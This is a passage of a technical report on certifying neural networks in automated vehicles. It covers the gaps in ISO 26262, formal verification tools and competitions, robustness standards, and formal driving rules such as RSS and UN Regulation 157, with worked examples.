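| Situation | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
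| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian-recognition network has both problems, and the report gives no score for that combination. But any method that still applies under both problems must also apply under each one alone, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods can remain.

Salay and Czarnecki retain formal verification in a reduced form. Engineers would have to prove that the trained network satisfies the partial specification, and the proof would cover only what that specification includes. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki could cite only early proposals and tools such as Reluplex, a 2017 program that checks stated properties of networks.

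The recommendation of formal notations is easier to apply to neural networks. Salay and Czarnecki observe that network developers already use mathematical notation, typically for the loss function, the formula that measures the network's error during training. A developer could plausibly offer this as a formal notation under ISO 26262. But a loss function describes how the network learns and doesn't define a pedestrian, so it provides no property to prove about recognition.

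The report also finds a conflict over test results. Under ISO 26262, a unit that fails a known test case has a serious problem at any ASIL, because a programmer can always correct an error that a test has revealed. Neural networks normally get some test images wrong, and retraining to correct one error can introduce others. The standard allows hardware a small failure rate but allows software none, a distinction that Spanfelner and colleagues had wanted to relax.

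### The Swedish workshops

The SMILE project put these questions to people in industry. Its members were the research institute RISE, the truck maker AB Volvo, Volvo Cars, and the engineering companies QRTech and Semcon. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops, a review of 64 papers, and a survey that 49 practitioners answered in the summer of 2017.

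The workshops used a running example of a neural network that detects animals on the road from camera images. Participants wanted it neither to miss an animal nor to brake needlessly, even at dusk, in rain or against the sun, but they could not say how to certify it. They asked whether a network is a software unit or a larger component, and which measure of accuracy belongs in the requirements. ISO 26262 calls for full test coverage of software, and they asked what that would mean for a network. They also asked whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure, subject to the target rates that the standard sets for hardware.

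Borg and colleagues conclude that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). Their conclusion is not fully independent confirmation of the Canadian analysis, because the researchers presented their reading at some of the workshops and the article cites Salay and colleagues for the same point. The unanswered questions are better evidence, because they came up when engineers experienced with the standard tried to apply it to a particular case.

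Some participants still wanted exact specifications and asked for a formal or semi-formal notation for safety requirements on networks. Eight of the reviewed papers proposed formal methods, but none of the solutions in the review addressed how to specify requirements. Survey respondents most often rated formal methods "moderately promising" and simulated test cases "extremely promising". The sample was small and came from the project's contacts and from LinkedIn groups. Only 20 respondents worked mainly with cars, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning.

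Borg and colleagues doubted that ISO 26262 could be patched and called for new standards. They planned to work next on a safety cage, a runtime monitor that compares each camera image with the kind of data the network was trained on. If the image is too unfamiliar, the cage switches control to a conventional program that engineers can specify and verify by established methods. The cage cannot help when the network misreads a familiar scene, and the conventional program has to bring the car to safety without the network's information about the road.

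### The second and third editions

ISO (2018) published the second edition of the software part that December, with no rules for trained networks. Its scope, as reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. Spanfelner and colleagues had argued that the second edition had to cover functional insufficiencies, since even an airbag depends on imperfect assumptions, and that a standard which consistently left out all such systems would be "largely useless". ISO instead dealt with insufficiencies in a separate document, which became ISO 21448. This kept ISO 26262 manageable, but it meant that a fault in the code that runs a network falls under ISO 26262, while the network's failure to recognise a cyclist falls under ISO 21448.

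ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2024, and it is still in force. Work on a third edition had already begun. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported plans to adapt the software part to machine learning and to extend one of its annexes for the same purpose. Those plans predate the drafting. *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the software part's revision to 21 October 2024. In July 2026, *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, still listed the validation of machine learning among the gaps for the committees to close, mentioning training data and networks whose performance drifts over time.

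The publication date has also moved. HORIBA MIRA, a British engineering company, expected the third edition in late 2027 in its presentation *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), and Omnex expects it in the second quarter of 2028. Omnex's date may be too late, since it did not expect a formal draft for voting until the end of 2027, and ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of the hardware part on 14 October 2026.

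The hardware draft still limits its scope to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance. If the software part keeps the same limits, the third edition could guide carmakers in developing a network carefully, but it would not cover whether the network recognises pedestrians well enough. ISO has meanwhile published its main guidance on AI in cars separately, as ISO/PAS 8800.

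The committees behind IEC 61508 have also addressed AI in separate documents. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) discusses how to apply IEC 61508 to AI, but it is only a Technical Report. A Technical Specification is to follow. IEC closed the comment period on the specification's third part, a collection of examples, in April 2026.

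## Proving properties of neural networks, 2017 to 2026

Salay and Czarnecki wanted engineers to prove that a trained network meets a partial specification, but in 2018 they could cite only early tools for doing so. A trained network is a fixed formula, so a program can calculate the network's possible outputs for a whole range of inputs at once.

### A proof about two neurons

Most of these proofs concern networks built from a simple function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. A very small network with two of them is:

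*y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)*

When the input *x* is 1, the output *y* is also 1. Suppose the specification allows the output to rise only slightly if the input is off by up to 0.1:

*For every x with 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1, y ≤ 1.05.*

One way to check this is to calculate with ranges, a form of abstract interpretation. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Since *x* − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 0.1. The output must then lie between 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 1.1 − 0 = 1.1. This does not prove the property, because 1.1 is more than 1.05. It is not a counterexample either, because reaching 1.1 would require *x* to be 1.1 in the first term and at most 1 in the second, which is impossible.

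Splitting the range at *x* = 1, where the second ReLU switches on, gives the exact answer. When *x* ≤ 1, the second term is 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. When *x* ≥ 1, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds. But each additional ReLU that might switch can double the number of cases.

A cheaper method puts a straight line under the ReLU. For any slope *a* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) is at least *a*(*x* − 1), and therefore:

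*y ≤ x − a(x − 1) ≤ 1.1 − 0.1a*

A slope of *a* = 0 gives a limit of 1.1, which is too weak to prove the property, but any slope of at least 0.5 proves it without a split. Modern tools search for good slopes automatically and split only where the slopes are not enough.

For networks that recognise images, the property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. It means that the network's answer stays correct under all changes of a stated kind and size to one given input. If *F* is the network, *x* an image with the correct label *c*, and *δ* the largest change allowed to any pixel value, the formula is:

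*For every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ at every pixel value i, F(x′) = c.*

A tool that checks this can find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time. A counterexample is a slightly altered image that the network gets wrong.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, tools for proving properties of neural networks could handle perhaps 10 to 20 inner neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300. The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype originally looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which its developers replaced with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces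 of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

Splitting all 300 ReLUs would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It looks for a counterexample while temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have impossible values, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

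They tried ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are best) | 45 | proved for 41, no result for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
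| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no result | ran out of time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, which simulations had also shown. Another property failed on 35 networks because the specification was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and this behaviour was judged acceptable on reflection.

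Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one network at five inputs. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds with *δ* = 0.01 and four hours with *δ* = 0.1. They cautioned that Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle make a result wrong.

ACAS Xu was unusually convenient to verify. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that the table that the networks replaced had already defined what they should do. Khlaaf and Ryan, who wrote the part on formal verification, expect that similar methods could work for some of the planning software in an automated car. They do not expect this for perception, which has no such definition.

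### The verification competition

Researchers have developed many more tools since Reluplex. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) sort most of them into three families, based on logical solvers, numerical optimisation and abstract interpretation. They compare these tools with those that aircraft makers use on conventional code, which can analyse programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. They conclude that, by that standard, a tool for networks should run automatically and remain sound even when the computer rounds its numbers.

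An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has measured progress since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, up from seven the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won both times. It adjusts slopes as in the two-neuron example and combines this with branch and bound. It calculates a limit for the whole range of inputs, splits the problem if the limit is too weak, and discards each part as soon as it has proved it. It does much of this work in parallel on graphics processors.

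In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. The tools now get 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, some of which originally took days.

A success rate of 94% does not mean that tools can verify 94% of what engineers might ask. The people who propose the problems choose networks and properties that the tools have some chance of handling, and some of them remove the easiest cases. The networks have nevertheless grown a great deal, as these examples from 2026 show:

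| Network | Weights | Input values | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | suitable advice in given situations |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | label unchanged if every value shifts by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | label unchanged under five sizes of shift |
| VGGNet16, for everyday images | 138 million | 150,528 | label unchanged if between one pixel and all pixels shift |

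The number of weights in a neural network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. A large network can be easier to verify when only one pixel of the input changes, because most of the network behaves almost as it did before and few ReLUs can switch on or off. Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, are hard to verify even when they are tiny.

Several of the problems come from driving. The traffic sign networks distinguish 43 German signs. Their 45 cases use nine images in all, and the tools have eight minutes to check each case. Another problem uses a reduced version of the object detector YOLO on 52-by-52-pixel images. It requires that at least one of the network's boxes still detects the same object after any small change to the image. The 2026 competition also had 50 problems about a network for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a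 safe distance from the one in front.

Engineers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but larger guarantees come with lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for two networks of the same design, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. The first, trained for changes of up to 2/255, labelled 84% of the images correctly and was provably robust on 66%. The second, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%. Even with up to 1,000 seconds for each image, α,β-CROWN reached no result for 5% of the cases across the six networks in this set.

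The tools can also be wrong. In the 2026 main track, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers now include problems whose answers they already know. In the longer term, they want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check. Until then, an assessor who receives a result about a neural network usually has to trust the tool.

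### Why small pixel changes say little about pedestrians

Katz and colleagues defined local robustness slightly differently from the formula above, requiring only that the label stay the same. By that definition, a network that labels every image "empty road" is robust. Requiring the correct label solves this problem, but the proof then covers only labelled images and their near copies, and a car will encounter pedestrians who appear in none of them.

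Limiting how much each pixel can change is also badly suited to the task. With *δ* = 2/255, each pixel value can change by less than 1% of its range. If a pedestrian in a black coat takes a step in front of a white wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat change by almost the full range. Any *δ* large enough to include that step would also include a picture of the wall with nobody in front of it, and the network would be required to label that picture "pedestrian" too.

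Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that they "fail to see the claim" about a vehicle's safety that local robustness could support. This is a little too strong, because camera noise changes many pixels slightly, and a proof can show that such noise will not alter the network's answer on particular images. But such a proof would be a very small part of the argument that a car brakes for pedestrians.

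### Haze, blur and moving cameras

Researchers have tried to replace arbitrary pixel changes with changes that happen on roads. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, wrote formulas for haze, contrast and blur. Their formula for haze is:

*new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour*

With *ε* = 0 haze leaves the image unchanged, and with *ε* = 1 it turns the image into a single flat colour. Every pixel can change a great deal, but all the changes depend on one number, which makes a proof manageable. Paterson and colleagues used Marabou, a solver that includes the Reluplex procedure, to cover every level of haze up to a given limit. They only ran tests for the contrast formula, which makes bright areas brighter and dark areas darker, and the blur formula, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

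The first trial used six networks that recognise seven German speed limit signs. The two best networks were about 98% accurate, but the proofs covered only the two smallest, with accuracies of 82% and 85%, on 30 images of one sign. On one image, the first small network tolerated haze up to *ε* = 0.62 and the second only up to 0.53. Under arbitrary pixel changes, the usual measure, the limits were 0.002 for the first and 0.006 for the second. An engineer who relied on the usual measure would therefore have chosen the network that tolerates less haze on this image.

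For all 30 images, testing found the same haze limit as the proof. In a second trial, with photographs of animals and vehicles, the proof found a failure that testing had missed. A network mistook a truck for a car at a haze level of *ε* = 0.07, recognised it again at 0.18, and failed again at 0.365. The test procedure repeatedly halved the search range. After a correct answer at 0.25, it tested only thicker haze, so it reported 0.365 as the limit.

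The haze formula assumes that haze is equally thick everywhere, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A proof about the formula may therefore not apply on a foggy road. Salay and Czarnecki had suggested generating snow with a trained network, and one VNN-COMP problem does something similar. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, a second estimates the distance from the image, and the tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the given value. The proof covers only images the first network can generate, and somebody still has to show that these resemble real camera images.

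Other proofs cover realistic changes, but only tiny ones. Another VNN-COMP problem is to determine whether a network still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees.

### Trials on driving networks

Some of the earliest work on verifying neural networks for cars came from fortiss, a research institute in Munich. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) studied a network that suggests how a car on a motorway should move. Its 84 inputs describe the car's speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, so engineers could write a safety property without mentioning pixels. The property was that the network must never suggest moving left at high speed if there is a vehicle on the left.

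The researchers first checked that the training data contained no examples of this dangerous manoeuvre. They then translated each network into linear constraints, some of which involve whole-number variables that record whether a ReLU is on or off, and had a solver look for the highest sideways speed. They did this for networks of several sizes, trained on the same data:

| Size of network | Highest speed to the left | Computing time |
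|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | not found, but proved to be at most 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

Clean training data did not guarantee safe behaviour. The worst network would move the car left more than four times as fast as the best one. The guarantee proved for the largest network is weak, because a car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre lane in just over a second.

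Networks that process camera images are harder to verify because they can have millions of neurons, and a condition such as "the road bends to the right" has no definition in pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined a network from Audi that uses camera images to calculate the next point the car should drive to. They trained a small additional network to recognise the condition from values near the end of the main network. A tool can then analyse only the last layers and check, for example, that the main network never directs the car left when the additional network reports a right-hand bend.

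This makes the proof feasible by assuming that the additional network is right about the bend and that the values entering the last layers stay within the range the proof covers. A runtime monitor can check the range while the car drives, but it cannot detect whether the additional network is wrong about the bend.

Engineers also keep retraining their networks, which normally invalidates earlier proofs. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to reuse parts of an old proof, and tests the method on a camera-guided model car at one-tenth scale. The method stores the range of values that each layer produced in the first proof. If the early layers of the retrained network stay within their stored ranges, the old conclusions about unchanged later layers still apply. For four retrained networks, checking took less than a tenth of the original effort. But the proofs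 covered only the layers after the convolutional ones, which process the image first, because the tools could not handle convolutions.

More recent projects have tried to train networks to satisfy the required property. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, used differentiable logics to train a network that navigates by camera. Differentiable logics turn a logical rule into a number that measures how badly the network violates it, so training can reduce violations along with ordinary errors. A separate verifier still has to check the finished network.

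Proofs can also cover the movement of the whole car. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. They modelled a car in a single motorway lane with other cars ahead or behind, and proved that the car in this model never collides, however long the trip lasts and even if its reaction time and braking force vary. For the proof to apply, the neural controller has to meet its conditions, which engineers can verify or enforce with a runtime monitor. As with ACAS Xu, trying to prove the property also exposed mistakes outside the network. The written specification disagreed with the simulator that came with the case study, and numerous counterexamples pointed to faults in the training environment.

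### A standard for the method

In August 2023, some of this research entered an International Standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a network is robust. It describes three steps: model the network, state the requirement mathematically, and run a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The standard covers four kinds of property:

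- Stability means that the output stays the same while the input varies within a stated domain. Local robustness is an example.
- Sensitivity measures how much the output varies, and suits networks that calculate a number, such as a distance.
- Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the answer. An engineer might check that a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels and not by the background.
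- Reachability concerns a network that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as an aircraft controller that must never reach a collision. It requires a model of how the environment responds.

Most of the binding wording covers how developers specify what they want to prove. A developer who wants to prove that a network handles noisy inputs "shall" express a stability property, and must define the domain, the possible outputs and the expected result. For sensitivity, the developer must define the domain and the thresholds. Anyone who compares two networks must use the same task, domain and objective for both. The domain must have clearly defined attributes, such as image size or lighting. The advice that training data be representative uses the weaker "should".

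These rules would prevent a developer from simply claiming that a network is "formally verified", which Ladkin complained that IEC 61508 allowed. But developers still choose the size of the changes, and a proof for one image and a tiny *δ* can satisfy the definition of stability. ISO/IEC acknowledges that a local guarantee does not extend even to other images in the same dataset. The result for relevance may be a matter of opinion, and the standard suggests that experts who disagree could vote.

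The standard mentions self-driving vehicles as an example but is not a car standard, and its mandatory references are two general AI standards. ISO 26262 (2018) and ISO 21448 (2022) predate it, so they cannot cite it. It is unclear whether any later car rule does. Carmakers are free to ignore the standard unless such a rule or a contract requires them to follow it.

Aviation has connected the methods more closely to approval. In April 2023, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace reported on a joint study that applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, such methods can provide evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the objectives in the agency's guidance on certifying machine learning.

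Requirements are much easier to specify for a network that monitors a bearing than for one that detects pedestrians. Collins contributed networks for the same kind of estimate to VNN-COMP. Their properties include monotonicity, meaning that the output may move only in the expected direction as an input changes. For instance, an estimate of remaining life should not rise when the signs of wear increase. An error in ForMuLA also had limited consequences, because ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance.

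EASA is more cautious about scale than the ISO/IEC standard, which notes the problem but considers formal methods applicable to all types of neural network. EASA concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. It planned to use the results in a research project it had launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect and two other organisations. The networks for estimating remaining life that Collins contributed to VNN-COMP have at most 800 inputs. The reduced YOLO detector has 8,112, and a two-megapixel colour camera produces about six million values per image.

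## Formal rules for how a car should drive, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, companies, standards committees and the United Nations have used formulas to write rules for how a car should move, leaving other methods to show that the car perceives the road correctly. The rules need only distances, speeds and times, while a proof that a network recognises pedestrians needs a definition of a pedestrian in pixels.

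### Mobileye's safe distance

The best-known rules come from Mobileye, a driver assistance company that belonged to Intel. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate this, and start again after any change to the planning software. Rushby had described the same problem for aircraft. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues instead proposed writing down rules for careful driving, which they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and proving that the planning software follows them.

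RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues condensed the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

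The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes some time to respond and, in the worst case, is still accelerating during that time. Let *v* be the rear car's speed, *w* the front car's speed, *t* the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response, *b* the least braking it then applies, and *f* the greatest braking of the front car. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *b* from a speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. The safe distance follows in four steps:

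1. During the response, the rear car travels *vt* + ½*at*², and its speed rises to *v* + *at*.
2. It then brakes to a stop over a distance of (*v* + *at*)²/2*b*.
3. The front car stops over a distance of *w*²/2*f*.
4. The initial gap must cover the difference:

*d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2f*

If the result is negative, any gap is enough. Comparing where the cars stop is sufficient because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. The front car brakes harder, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped.

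For example, two cars might be travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The rear car travels 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres before it brakes, and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs up to 23²/8 = 66.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs at least 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 62.6 metres.

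The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| none | 62.6 m |
| response time of 0.5 s | 43.2 m |
| no acceleration during the response | 45.0 m |
| rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 40.6 m |
| all three of these changes | 18.3 m |
| front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| front car can stop instantly | 87.6 m |

The formula covers one braking manoeuvre. To cover a whole trip, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*, and define a proper response to it. The rear car may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. When the gap next becomes too small, the proper response brings the car back to a safe gap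 or to a standstill without a collision, and the same argument applies from there. But if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops faster than its brakes could stop it, the assumption about *f* is false and the proof no longer applies.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too small. In heavy traffic, the planning software calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each neighbouring car and applies the strictest. This works because the basic rules never require a car to speed up for the car behind while it brakes for the car in front.

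Other researchers have since given RSS a firmer basis in logic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye wrote RSS as equations of motion and not in a logic, so nobody could formally derive the rules' consequences. It restates the rules as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof of the lengthwise rules in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Prebet and colleagues used for motorway driving. It also describes a way to turn the proven model into Python code that keeps the guarantee.

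### What IEEE 2846 kept

IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards, set up a working group on such models. The draft scope in a status report by IEEE (2020) covered the minimum assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, methods for verifying conformance, and an example of a conforming model.

The standard, IEEE 2846-2022, came out in April 2022, and only its assumptions are binding. The verification methods and examples are for information, according to the working group's web page, *WG*. For instance, a developer whose car follows another must consider how hard the car in front might reasonably brake, but the standard doesn't set a value for that braking or a formula for the safe distance. One company could assume 8 m/s² and another 10 m/s², and their safe distances in the example above would then be 62.6 and 67.6 metres.

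The committee's membership may help explain this. Its chair, Jack Weast, stepped down after taking a new position at Intel, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo, a competitor of Mobileye, became acting chair (IEEE, 2022). Competing companies could probably agree more easily on what a model must consider than on one company's formula.

IEEE later published a recommended practice, 3321-2024, which describes how developers can find suitable values. Both documents warn that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

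### An inequality in UN law

The United Nations did put numbers into law with UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car on motorways without constant supervision. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation dates from June 2020 and came into force in January 2021. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the current series of amendments allows up to 130 km/h (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023).

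One clause deals with a slower car that cuts in from the next lane. It uses the time to collision, or TTC, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. The automated car must avoid a collision if:

*TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s*

Here *v_rel* is the difference in speed. Time is measured from the moment the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. The other car must also keep a steady speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

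The inequality comes from a braking calculation. A car that starts braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds closes the gap by 0.35 × *v_rel* + *v_rel*²/12 before it slows to the other car's speed. Dividing this distance by *v_rel* gives the right-hand side.

Suppose the automated car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car cuts in at 18 m/s, which is 12 m/s slower. The limit is then 12/12 + 0.35 = 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 metres. If the car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the TTC is 1.67 seconds and the automated car must avoid a collision. At 15 metres, the TTC is 1.25 seconds and this clause does not require it to avoid a collision, though it must still try to reduce the risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running log of amendments, lists no later change to the inequality.

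Regulation 157 also sets a following distance for speeds up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h it is 1.6 seconds of travel, or 26.7 metres. RSS would require 49 metres at that speed under the assumptions of the worked example, or 14 metres under the three more favourable assumptions from the table. Above 60 km/h, the car has to keep the distance that national traffic rules prescribe.

### Two models of a careful driver

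Beyond these specific cases, an automated car must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Whether a collision is preventable depends on what a competent and careful human driver could do. Regulation 157 includes two mathematical models of such a driver as guidance. An assessor simulates a scenario with one of these models driving the car. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated car should too.

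In the first model, sideways movement of up to 37.5 centimetres from the middle of a lane counts as normal wandering. Once another car moves further than that, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The driver then brakes hard, at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds.

The second model comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) argued in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that good drivers anticipate danger and slow down gently before it becomes an emergency. Their fuzzy safety model uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

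The model first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car has passed. If so, it calculates two distances. If the other car braked hard, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² would be enough at the larger distance, but the automated car would need 6 m/s² at the smaller one. The danger value is 0 above the larger distance and 1 below the smaller one, and it rises linearly in between. The model multiplies this value by 4 m/s² to set the braking. A second danger value, which assumes that the other car keeps its speed, raises the braking from 4 towards 6 m/s² when a collision is close.

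With the speeds from the cut-in example, 30 and 18 m/s, the two models respond very differently:

| Gap to the other car | First model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m | no braking | brakes at 2.6 m/s² |
| 24 m | about to brake at up to 7.6 m/s² | brakes at 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | brakes at up to 7.6 m/s² | brakes at 6 m/s² |

The table leaves out reaction times and assumes that the automated car has not yet slowed down.

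Mattas and colleagues compared four models: the cut-in inequality, the first driver model, RSS and their own fuzzy model. They simulated each model's response to traffic scenarios, noted which collisions it could prevent, and checked the results against recordings of human drivers on motorways. The other three models either do nothing or brake fully, so they fail to prevent collisions that a defensive driver would avoid. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* concludes that the fuzzy model was the most suitable, and that model became part of the proposal to amend Regulation 157. The researchers were judging their own model, and the recordings showed everyday driving, in which near-accidents are rare.

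Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, researchers in Sweden and Britain, ran a harder test in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024). They took 38 cut-ins from an American study of everyday driving in which a human driver had narrowly avoided a crash by braking. They reconstructed each event, removed the driver's braking, and let each benchmark model respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

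The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, typically by half a second, and crashed in three. It reacts to the other car's position but not to its sideways speed, and all three crashes involved cars that moved across quickly. The fuzzy model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 events, by more than 2 seconds in five of them, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

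The sideways check explains much of this caution. In the 90-metre example, with cars 4.5 metres long, the automated car needs over 8 seconds to pass the other car. If the other car is 1.5 metres to the side and drifts over at only 20 centimetres per second, it would reach the automated car's path before then. The model therefore brakes, even though the other driver may only be wandering within the lane.

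Both errors matter for approval. If the benchmark driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable and the automated car doesn't have to avoid it, even if ordinary people did. If the benchmark driver brakes too early, manufacturers may have to prevent collisions that no careful person could. The drivers in this test were also younger than average and probably not especially careful, so a model of a careful driver should have responded sooner than they did. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement.

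### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Other researchers have translated the highway code itself. Most use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of this work, gives a simple example: if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. A literal translation would be:

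*always (red → eventually stopped before the line)*

This has an unintended consequence. If the light turns green while the car is still approaching, the car must stop anyway. A better version is:

*always ((red and before the line) → next (before the line))*

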